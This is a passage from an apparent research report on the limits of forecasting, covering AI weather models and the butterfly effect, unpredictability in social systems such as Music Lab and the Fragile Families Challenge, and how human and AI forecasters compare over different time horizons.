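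The same review describes two weaknesses in AI models. They can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from their training data and are often the events users most want to foresee. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, the AI models tested in the review gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but got the storm's intensity wrong. A second statistical model corrected much of that error. AI models also still depend on physics-based models, which help to produce their training data and the starting states for their forecasts.

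### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

In a physics-based model, a tiny error first grows in storm clouds. It changes where the clouds are within 6 to 12 hours, then spreads outwards and reaches the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether the same happens in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, by shrinking the usual uncertainty in the starting state by a factor of 1,000. In a physics-based model, the small differences between forecasts grew extremely fast at first. In Pangu-Weather, they grew almost as slowly as large ones, and after three days their energy was five orders of magnitude too small. Anyone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate the limit of forecasting would wrongly conclude that there is no limit.

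This failure barely affects ordinary forecasts. Selz notes that rapid error growth from small scales dominates only once the starting error falls to 10–20% of its present level. Above that level, errors in the large patterns dominate, and Pangu-Weather handles those fairly well. A model can therefore forecast accurately today and still produce a badly wrong estimate of how much forecasts could improve.

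Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, looked for the cause by training one network on ERA5 to predict the weather a day ahead and an identical network to predict the weather a day earlier. By the 0.6 threshold, the forward network was useful to 9.1 days ahead and the backward network to 6.5 days into the past.

The second result should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing erase differences in the atmosphere, much as stirring erases the pattern of milk in coffee, and a backwards calculation has to recreate those differences from almost nothing. Small errors then grow rapidly, and when the researchers ran a physical model backwards, it failed catastrophically. They say that skilful prediction of the past appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

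Their explanation is coarse-graining, meaning the training data leave out small, fast motions and some variables. A network trained only on large patterns a day apart can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on those patterns, but it doesn't simulate individual thunderstorms, where an error could grow. The system it learns is smoother than the real atmosphere and closer to reversible. This would explain its good forecasts, its lack of a butterfly effect and its skill at predicting the past.

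Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation on a set of equations by Lorenz in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data from this system that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals behaved like the AI weather models. Those trained on the complete data behaved like the real system, in that tiny errors grew rapidly and prediction of the past broke down, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the network with the coarsest data than in the true system. A smaller exponent in the network doesn't slow the growth of errors in the system itself, so the coarse network's success suggests that most of the fast variables' effect on the slow ones averages out.

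The researchers then ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, without retraining them. Switching from the 24-hour version to the 1-hour version cut the useful range from 9.3 days to 2.0 and made tiny errors grow quickly, starting at the smallest scales.

Part of that drop may have a simpler cause. A two-day forecast takes 48 passes through the 1-hour network but only two through the 24-hour one, and each pass adds the network's own mistakes. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, had already found with a small network that a single long step forecasts better, and further ahead, than many short ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the 1-hour version produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, which is a warning sign. They call the growth "butterfly-like" but don't claim it is the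 real butterfly effect. The experiment with Lorenz's equations is better evidence for coarse-graining, because the researchers could vary which scales were in the data.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the earlier test to six AI models of very different designs. Some showed no rapid growth of small errors. In others the growth came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on the type of processor. Since design made so little difference, Selz and Craig suspected the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree, but reject the narrower suggestion that the cause is how reanalyses blend observations with a model, because the effect was also missing from networks they had trained on purely simulated weather. They also reject the idea that networks miss the effect because training for the smallest average error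 blurs their forecasts. Their networks for Lorenz's equations were trained that way and still showed rapid growth once the data were complete.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on model design. Their September 2026 study, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way it adds random noise, its coarse grid, or a training target that left out the smallest scales. The last two explanations are close to coarse-graining. In the other three models, errors at the 400 km scale were already as large as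 they could get at the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about growth at that scale. It is also limited to forecasts that began on a single date in June 2021.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim a much longer range. They took GraphCast forecasts for 2020 and asked whether some other starting state, close to the one in ERA5, would have led to a better forecast. The search had four steps:

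1. Run GraphCast from the ERA5 starting state for two days and measure the error against what ERA5 shows for those two days.
2. Trace the error back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would reduce it.
3. Make those changes and repeat, up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and start again from the improved state.

The researchers extended the search to 14 days for 732 starting times. The average error at day ten fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of those times, they extended the search to 32 days. Forecasts from the resulting states stayed useful (an ACC of at least 0.6) until day 27.5 and statistically significant until day 33.

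The method requires data on the later weather, because the search for a starting state compares the forecast with what happened on each day up to day 32. Nearly all the extra skill falls within the period that the researchers used to choose that state. They say they have no way to find such states in real time.

Vonich and Hakim's other results suggest that finding these corrections would be very hard. The corrections for temperature, wind and pressure heights typically stayed similar for only 1 to 1.5 days, so yesterday's correction is a poor guide to today's. Adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by just 1–2%. For searches beyond 14 days, 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, was not precise enough. Small random changes to the starting state caused errors in GraphCast that doubled about once a day. At that rate, the horizon formula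 implies that going from 10 days to 27 through better measurement alone would require a starting error more than 100,000 times smaller.

Some of the gain is also specific to GraphCast. At day four, the corrected starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but they reduced Pangu-Weather's by only 21% and made some of its forecasts worse. The corrections must therefore cancel some of GraphCast's own mistakes as well as describe the atmosphere better. However, Pangu-Weather could use only part of the corrected information, so the 21% may understate the real improvement. Repeating 12 cases with a different reanalysis gave similar results, so the gain is unlikely to come from a quirk of ERA5.

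### What the gains amount to

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather skilfully from past data alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, using a method that finds the past day most like today and assumes the weather will take the same course. Neural networks learned to do it from about 40 years of records, because they fit a smooth rule for how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours and can apply what happened in one region to another. People had mistaken the amount of data one method needs for a limit on forecasting. A superhuman advisor might well overturn other estimates of this kind.

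Yet the useful range of forecasts has hardly increased. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather has a useful range of 9.3 days, close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues reported for ECMWF's physics-based model, although the two figures come from different tests. AI forecasts need far less computing power and are often more accurate at a given range, but AI has not doubled the range.

An advisor could plausibly extend forecasts by the 3 to 5 days that Zhang and colleagues think remain, if its users also built better instruments. Penn State, Zhang's university, expected such a gain to take decades, and at the historical rate it would take 30 to 50 years. Getting it at once would save lives and money. But a rival with a good public forecast already has about ten days of useful warning, so for large weather systems the user's advantage would mostly be in the few days after that.

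### Disputes about the ultimate limit

The two-week figure is an estimate for a single forecast of the weather at a given moment in the middle latitudes. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, and a figure of about 23 days for ensembles, which average out random errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that slow, large-scale patterns may be predictable for longer than two weeks. They also think finer models will probably reveal faster error growth, which would make their own estimate too optimistic.

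Researchers disagree more fundamentally about how strongly small-scale errors affect large weather patterns. Selz and Craig regard the butterfly effect as a real property of the atmosphere that AI models fail to capture. Vonich and Hakim reply that if small scales imposed a two-week limit, no starting state should give a skilful month-long forecast of the real atmosphere. For every date they tried, they found starting states that did. They conclude that small scales may affect large ones only weakly, and that the missing butterfly effect in AI models may not be a defect.

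Their argument has some merit, but the search could adjust around ten million numbers in each starting state to match weather that had already been recorded. Some of those adjustments may only have pushed GraphCast's forecast towards the known outcome, which would show little about how predictable the atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying their starting states in a traditional physics-based model. If the forecasts stayed accurate for a month in a model where small errors do grow rapidly, the case for a two-week limit would be much weaker.

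## Unpredictability in social systems

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere and can estimate how quickly errors grow. Nobody has equations like these for a music market, a riot or a childhood. Social outcomes can also be unpredictable without chaos in the strict sense.

One reason is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener downloads one at random, with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In this model, called the Pólya urn, every split of the first 1,000 listeners' downloads is equally likely, from 1,000–0 to 0–1,000. The first listener moves the shares from 50–50 to 67–33, but the thousandth moves them by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the shares soon settle. If one song gets 70 of the first 100 downloads, its long-run share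 has a 95% chance of being between about 60% and 78%. The winner is therefore impossible to predict before release but fairly easy to predict soon afterwards.

Thresholds also make social systems hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100 people, in which one person will riot unprompted, a second will join once one other person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the riot stops at one person. A survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

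An outcome can also depend on one powerful person, or on events in private life that nobody records.

### Eight histories of one market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. There, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. A second group also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

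The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. They measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's market share between worlds. For comparison, they split the group that saw no counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the gap between the halves.

The gaps were larger where people could see the download counts. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random positions. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both the unpredictability and the inequality between songs increased. Good songs did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

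Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has." Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of audience, so knowing more about either could not explain why a song succeeded in one world and failed in another. But different people visited each world, in a different order, and a forecaster who knew every visitor's tastes and time of arrival might have predicted the winners. Nobody could have known this before the site opened, so the uncertainty was irreducible in practice until then. The experiment also left out advertising and reviews, which the researchers expected to strengthen social influence in real markets. However, advertising also gives a seller some control over a song's early popularity.

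### How far a tweet will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link, using only what was known before the tweet went out. They scored their predictions with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ is the actual number of retweets, ŝᵢ the prediction and s̄ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time.

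The researchers had 852 million tweets, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The linked page's site, subject and past retweets | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The user's past retweets as well | 0.42 |
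| The same, for tweets with complete data | up to 0.48 |

With only the user's past retweets, the models predicted almost as well as they did with all the features combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random. That inference is weak, because the models had very little information about the content. They included the page's topic, inferred largely from words in its title, but not the text of the article or any measure of whether a joke was funny. The researchers acknowledged that new features or better models might improve the score.

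The researchers also simulated the spread of products through a network of 7 million people. Each person who adopts a product passes it on to each contact with a fixed probability. They ran the same product from the same starting person 1,000 times to measure how much the outcome varied by chance alone. If all products were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the starting person and exactly how infectious each product was could reach an R² of 0.93. If infectiousness varied by just 15% between products, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious products spread further and less predictably. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also reduced accuracy sharply. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

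A superhuman advisor could add only 0.12 to the best score of 0.48 if the true ceiling for Twitter is 0.60, but 0.45 if the ceiling is 0.93. The simulation can't establish which ceiling is correct, because its result depends on a simplified account of how people share things. Forecasts that use a tweet's first few retweets do much better, as the example of the two songs would suggest, but they come too late to help anyone decide what to write.

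### Six outcomes at age 15

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well 160 teams could predict individual life outcomes (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). They gave the teams data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables per family, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", and whether the household had been evicted, had suffered material hardship, or had a main carer who had lost a job or taken job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and were scored on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

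The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone. At 0.05, it was less than 3% smaller. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The choice of method made little difference, and the teams tended to fail on the same children, such as those with unusually high or low grades.

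The organisers did not know how to interpret this. One of them, Sara McLanahan, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families. They chose many of the children because their grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were.

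| Child | Predicted grade average (1–4) | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had helped to keep her life stable |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest option, "not very close", could express |

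Another child, Bella, was happy until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. No survey at age 9 could have recorded these later events.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes differ among children with identical survey records. The second, called learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such children. Lundberg and colleagues call the first term "irreducible", meaning that no prediction based on that survey can reduce it. A question about Lola's grandparents might have reduced it, so some of it is epistemic uncertainty, as defined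 earlier.

Learning error was probably large too. The training data covered only 2,121 children, and even if every variable had just two possible values, 2^12,942 different records would be possible. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Rare outcomes make this worse. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, only 6% of the training families had been evicted, which leaves around 130 examples of eviction at most.

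More families would reduce learning error and leave the other term unchanged. More questions would reduce the other term but could increase learning error. The interviews do not establish how much each contributed. They were also retrospective, and people can usually find a reason for bad grades once they know about them. Hennessey's quarrels with her mother seem a convincing explanation, but some children with equally difficult mothers presumably do well at school.

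Some of the error may come from how the outcomes were measured. The children reported their own grades, and a 2025 review, *Predictability of Complex Systems*, describes the Challenge's outcome data as sparse and noisy. A forecast that matched a child's real grades exactly would still be scored as inaccurate if the child misremembered them.

### When an assassin misses

AI Impacts left it to historians to decide whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, but the economists Jones and Olken found a way to test this statistically. For *Hit or Miss?* (2007), they collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They focused on the 251 in which the assassin actually fired the gun or set off the bomb, which killed 59 leaders. Whether the leader survived was often a matter of luck. In 1939, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so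 he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him. In 1976, a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders.

If luck decides whether a leader survives an assassination attempt, countries where the attempt succeeded should otherwise resemble those where it failed. Jones and Olken compared eight features of the two groups, including democracy, war and the leader's age, and found a statistically significant difference only in population. Differences that appeared after the attempts are therefore probably effects of the leaders' deaths.

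Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies within about a year if an autocrat was assassinated than if the attempt failed. Ten years later, they were 19 points more likely to be democracies. This difference had largely faded after twenty years, though later changes of leader were still more likely to follow the law. The deaths of democratic leaders had no such effect, and whether a leader died had no detectable effect on the start of new wars.

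A gust of wind could therefore alter a country's institutions for a decade, but that doesn't make politics chaotic. Democratic institutions survived assassinations, and even in autocracies most assassinations led to no transition. Assassinations are also rare. By the early 2000s, a leader's chance of being assassinated in a given year was below 0.3%. Multiplying that by 13 points gives about 0.04 percentage points a year, so assassinations explain very little of the uncertainty about any one country's institutions. Other accidents may add more. Jones and Olken found that natural and accidental deaths of autocrats also made institutional change more likely, but by much less.

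An advisor that could not predict where a bullet would hit could still use these results for conditional forecasts. If it learned that an attempt was coming, it should mostly become less certain about the country's future. About three quarters of attempts fail, and Jones and Olken estimate, more speculatively, that failures slightly reduce the chance of democracy. On average, an attempt therefore moves a country towards democracy only modestly, if at all.

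### Does failure prove that nothing could work?

A low R² can result from missing variables, too few cases, a poor model or true randomness, and the figure alone does not distinguish between them. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) simulated people on a network who choose between two options under the influence of others, then tried to predict how far a change would spread from features known in advance. Their regressions explained between 32% and 46% of the variation, depending on the type of network. Yet in a standard threshold model, the network, the thresholds and the people who start the change completely determine the result, so someone who knew all three could predict it exactly by running the model. An R² below one half is therefore possible even when nothing random happens after the start.

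The studies differ in which explanations they can exclude.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Music Lab | Ignorance of the songs or the general audience, and poor models, since it compares outcomes directly | Missing facts about individual visitors and when they arrived |
| Martin and colleagues' Twitter data | Too few cases, for a model this simple | Missing variables (especially content), poor models and randomness |
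| Martin and colleagues' simulation | Everything except randomness, within the simulated world | Whether real sharing works the same way |
| Fragile Families Challenge | One team's bad choice of method | Missing variables, too few families, untried methods and randomness |
| Lundberg and colleagues' interviews | Probably, a short list of obvious questions that the survey forgot to ask | How much of the error comes from each cause |
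| Jones and Olken's comparison | The claim that accidents never change institutions | How predictable institutions are overall |

The best test for irreducible uncertainty is to hold fixed everything a forecaster could know and see how much the outcome still varies. The Music Lab experiment did this with real people. The same test isn't possible for the children in the survey, because nobody can rerun a childhood and, with 12,942 variables, no two children are likely to have the same record. The agreement among the 160 teams is weaker evidence of irreducible uncertainty than it looks, because they all had the same families and the same questions.

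*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extends the negative result well beyond the Challenge's six outcomes, so those six probably weren't unusually hard to predict. *LifeSentence* (2026) aims to reduce learning error. An earlier system, life2vec, showed that the sequence of events in a life helps to predict mortality and other outcomes, but it had to learn everything from the records of six million Danes. Most long-running surveys follow only tens of thousands of people, so LifeSentence starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on life events written as sentences. This might supply some of the outside knowledge that Lundberg and colleagues thought necessary, but it could not have revealed when Bella was 9 that her father would die.

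New kinds of data may help more. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) bases the finding in its title on essays by Britons born in 1958. The Challenge data contained no genetic information because the organisers had removed it for privacy. But an essay is a sample of the writer's ability, so it should predict education better than it predicts an eviction. Results from one generation in one country also may not hold elsewhere.

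Given these results, we can't safely assume that a superhuman advisor could not beat the Challenge's scores, but the results also give no reason to expect near-perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes in survey data to usually be hard to predict, except over very short periods or where a person's past outcome is a good guide to the next one.

### Why totals are easier to predict

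Some social quantities are predictable decades ahead. Everyone who will be 65 in twenty years is already 45, so a demographer can count them, subtract the expected deaths and adjust for migration. The proportion of old people is a little harder to predict, because it also depends on how many children people will have.

Adding people together helps because their individual surprises partly cancel. Suppose each person's outcome has variance σ² and any two people's outcomes have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over n people is

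σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If a million 70-year-olds each have an independent 2% chance of dying this year, about 20,000 will die, and the total will be within 280 of that figure 95% of the time. A forecaster can predict this without knowing which of them will die. But if a flu season or a heatwave gives the deaths a correlation of just 0.0001, the margin becomes ten times as wide. Studying a larger group does not reduce the uncertainty in the death rate that comes from this correlation.

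In Music Lab, people's choices influenced each other through the download counts, so a larger audience would not necessarily have made the hits more predictable. In the two-song example, the final split is as uncertain after a million listeners as after a thousand. But averages over many separate cascades can be predictable. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that predicted the average size of cascades almost perfectly (R² of 0.98) but the size of individual cascades much less well (R² of 0.34).

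A government planning pensions needs to predict totals, and an advisor would give it little advantage over its rivals because they can usually read the same public projections. A court deciding whom to release before trial needs predictions about individuals, which are much less accurate than predictions of totals, but judges' own predictions are imperfect too. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine learning model could cut the number of people detained by 40% with no increase in crime.

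## How accurately people and AI systems forecast, by time horizon

Governments and firms often want forecasts of single events months or years away, such as an election, a ceasefire or the price of oil. Researchers have scored such forecasts since the 1980s. The scored forecasts by people look from a few weeks to 25 years ahead, while nearly all the evidence on AI systems comes from forecasts that look no more than a few months ahead.

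### Human forecasters, from months to decades

*Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about twenty years, they gave more than 80,000 probabilities, typically for three possible outcomes: no change, change in one direction, or change in the other. On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave every answer an equal chance, and in no subject did they clearly beat simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one theory. In *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the experts beat chance most easily one year ahead and came close to chance at three to five years.

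Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, most of which closed within a year. Each year the project named roughly the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams.

According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *Superforecasting* gives a smaller ratio, with superforecasters more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters at 100. The ratios may differ because the first comparison measures only how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, while the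 second measures overall accuracy. Either way, superforecasters could forecast at least three times as far ahead with the same accuracy, so much of the ordinary forecasters' error must have come from their own judgement and not from the events. Neither figure shows the limit of how far ahead superforecasters can forecast, because few of the questions ran long enough to find it.

A more recent paper by Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen covers much longer horizons. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the experts a fair chance, they chose two things that seldom change, which states have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes, and accuracy fell faster for borders as the horizon lengthened. A forecast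 of "no change" on such questions is usually right, so skill means identifying the few exceptions, which the nuclear specialists could do to some extent. Their success doesn't imply that experts can accurately forecast elections or share prices 25 years ahead, because those change all the time.

### Less noise, more than better information

A 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers divided forecasting error into three parts to investigate why some of the project's forecasters did better than others. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Lack of information means forecasts respond too weakly to facts that bear on the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone says 60% on Monday and 75% on Friday without learning anything in between. The project had improved accuracy by training people, putting them in teams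 and selecting the most talented. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and about a quarter each from less bias and more information.

An error in a forecast probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error. Forecasts that scatter around the right probability with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points therefore score 0.0225 worse on average. Averaging four independent forecasts halves the scatter and reduces this penalty to about 0.006.

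An AI system can easily reduce the noise in its forecasts by answering the same question several times and averaging the answers. Averaging removes only errors that differ from one answer to the next, and a misreading of the question may recur in every answer. Once noise reaches zero, an advisor can improve only by reducing bias or by learning more about the world.

### AI systems over weeks and months

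The Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is a scientific adviser, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Software generates its "dataset" questions from templates, using data from five public sources, including Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgement about one-off events.

In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead of the best AI system by 0.017 Brier points. A forecaster would score that much worse by always being 13 percentage points away from the right probability. The institute extrapolated that AI systems would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

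By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer.

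"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data provide almost no evidence of a difference. The values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, which makes a real human lead harder to rule out. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the latest models had answered none of the same questions. It adjusts scores for question difficulty to compare the two groups, but acknowledges that this grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

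The pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) objects to ForecastBench's results on market questions because the benchmark gives entrants the current market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Both may be good forecasters, but their market scores do not show that either had information that the market price did not already reflect.

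The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and AI systems on identical questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots (automated AI forecasters) answered 297 questions about events due to be settled between January and May. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on the site, answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots, which it had selected on the other questions. If a yes-or-no question resolves "yes", the bot team scores

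100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to what happened, as a share of the professionals' |
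|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but in neither season of 2026. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did win. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes.

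Individual professionals look stronger than the team results suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Averaging may have removed less noise for the professionals than for the bots because the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which would have made their errors more alike. Adding weak forecasters to a team does not help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten.

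AI systems had already finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup decided on 5 September 2026, in which hundreds of entrants forecast oil prices, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and other matters. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such contests to exhibition matches. The cup is therefore weaker evidence than the test against professionals of how AI systems compare with top human forecasters.

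Both kinds of evidence put the best AI systems close to the best people over a few months, and neither shows AI far ahead. AI's advantage in speed and cost is much clearer. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A user could ask hundreds of questions that were previously not worth the money. But a rival can buy the same service, and the winner of the cup was a bot that one man built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

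### What happens to AI forecasts further ahead

The cup covered about four months, and no one has tested AI forecasters rigorously over several years. Such a test would require researchers either to wait for the outcomes or to find a model whose training data excluded recent history. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting several years ahead.

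*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoided the wait for real-world outcomes by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. The researchers paused eleven games at turn 60 and gave language models a written report on each. The models forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, and the researchers then resumed the games to check the forecasts.

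The nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150, then improved to 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so by 150 turns the average model was doing worse than that. On questions about quantities, such as the number of cities a civilisation would have, the error grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns. Misreading the reports cannot explain this growth, because the models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. Ten people who tried similar questions did no better than if they had spread the probability evenly over the possible answers, but so small a group is a poor guide to human ability.

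*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that, for some quantities, more capable models forecast better at a shorter horizon but worse at a longer one. It ranked models by a combined score on standard AI tests and compared this with the accuracy of the ranges the models gave for future values. Across 28 models, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns.

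The same reversal appeared in records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, about zero at eight weeks and −0.41 at twenty. Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to exponential growth that suddenly ends. Stronger models detect the growth and extend it further, so their highest estimates are far too high when the epidemic peaks. In artificial data that grew linearly before crashing, stronger models kept their usual advantage.

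Relevant knowledge did not always improve forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Stronger models were again better at forecasting COVID-19 cases when they were told the country and start date, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation.

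These models worked from a fixed report or a list of numbers, without the search tools that systems like Cassi's use, so a complete forecasting system might avoid the mistake. Yes-or-no questions can easily fail to reveal it. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a forecaster loses no extra points for thinking they might reach a million. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Hospitals deciding how many beds to prepare and anyone insuring against a rare disaster need to know the range of possible outcomes. ForecastBench planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

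### Conditional and causal forecasts

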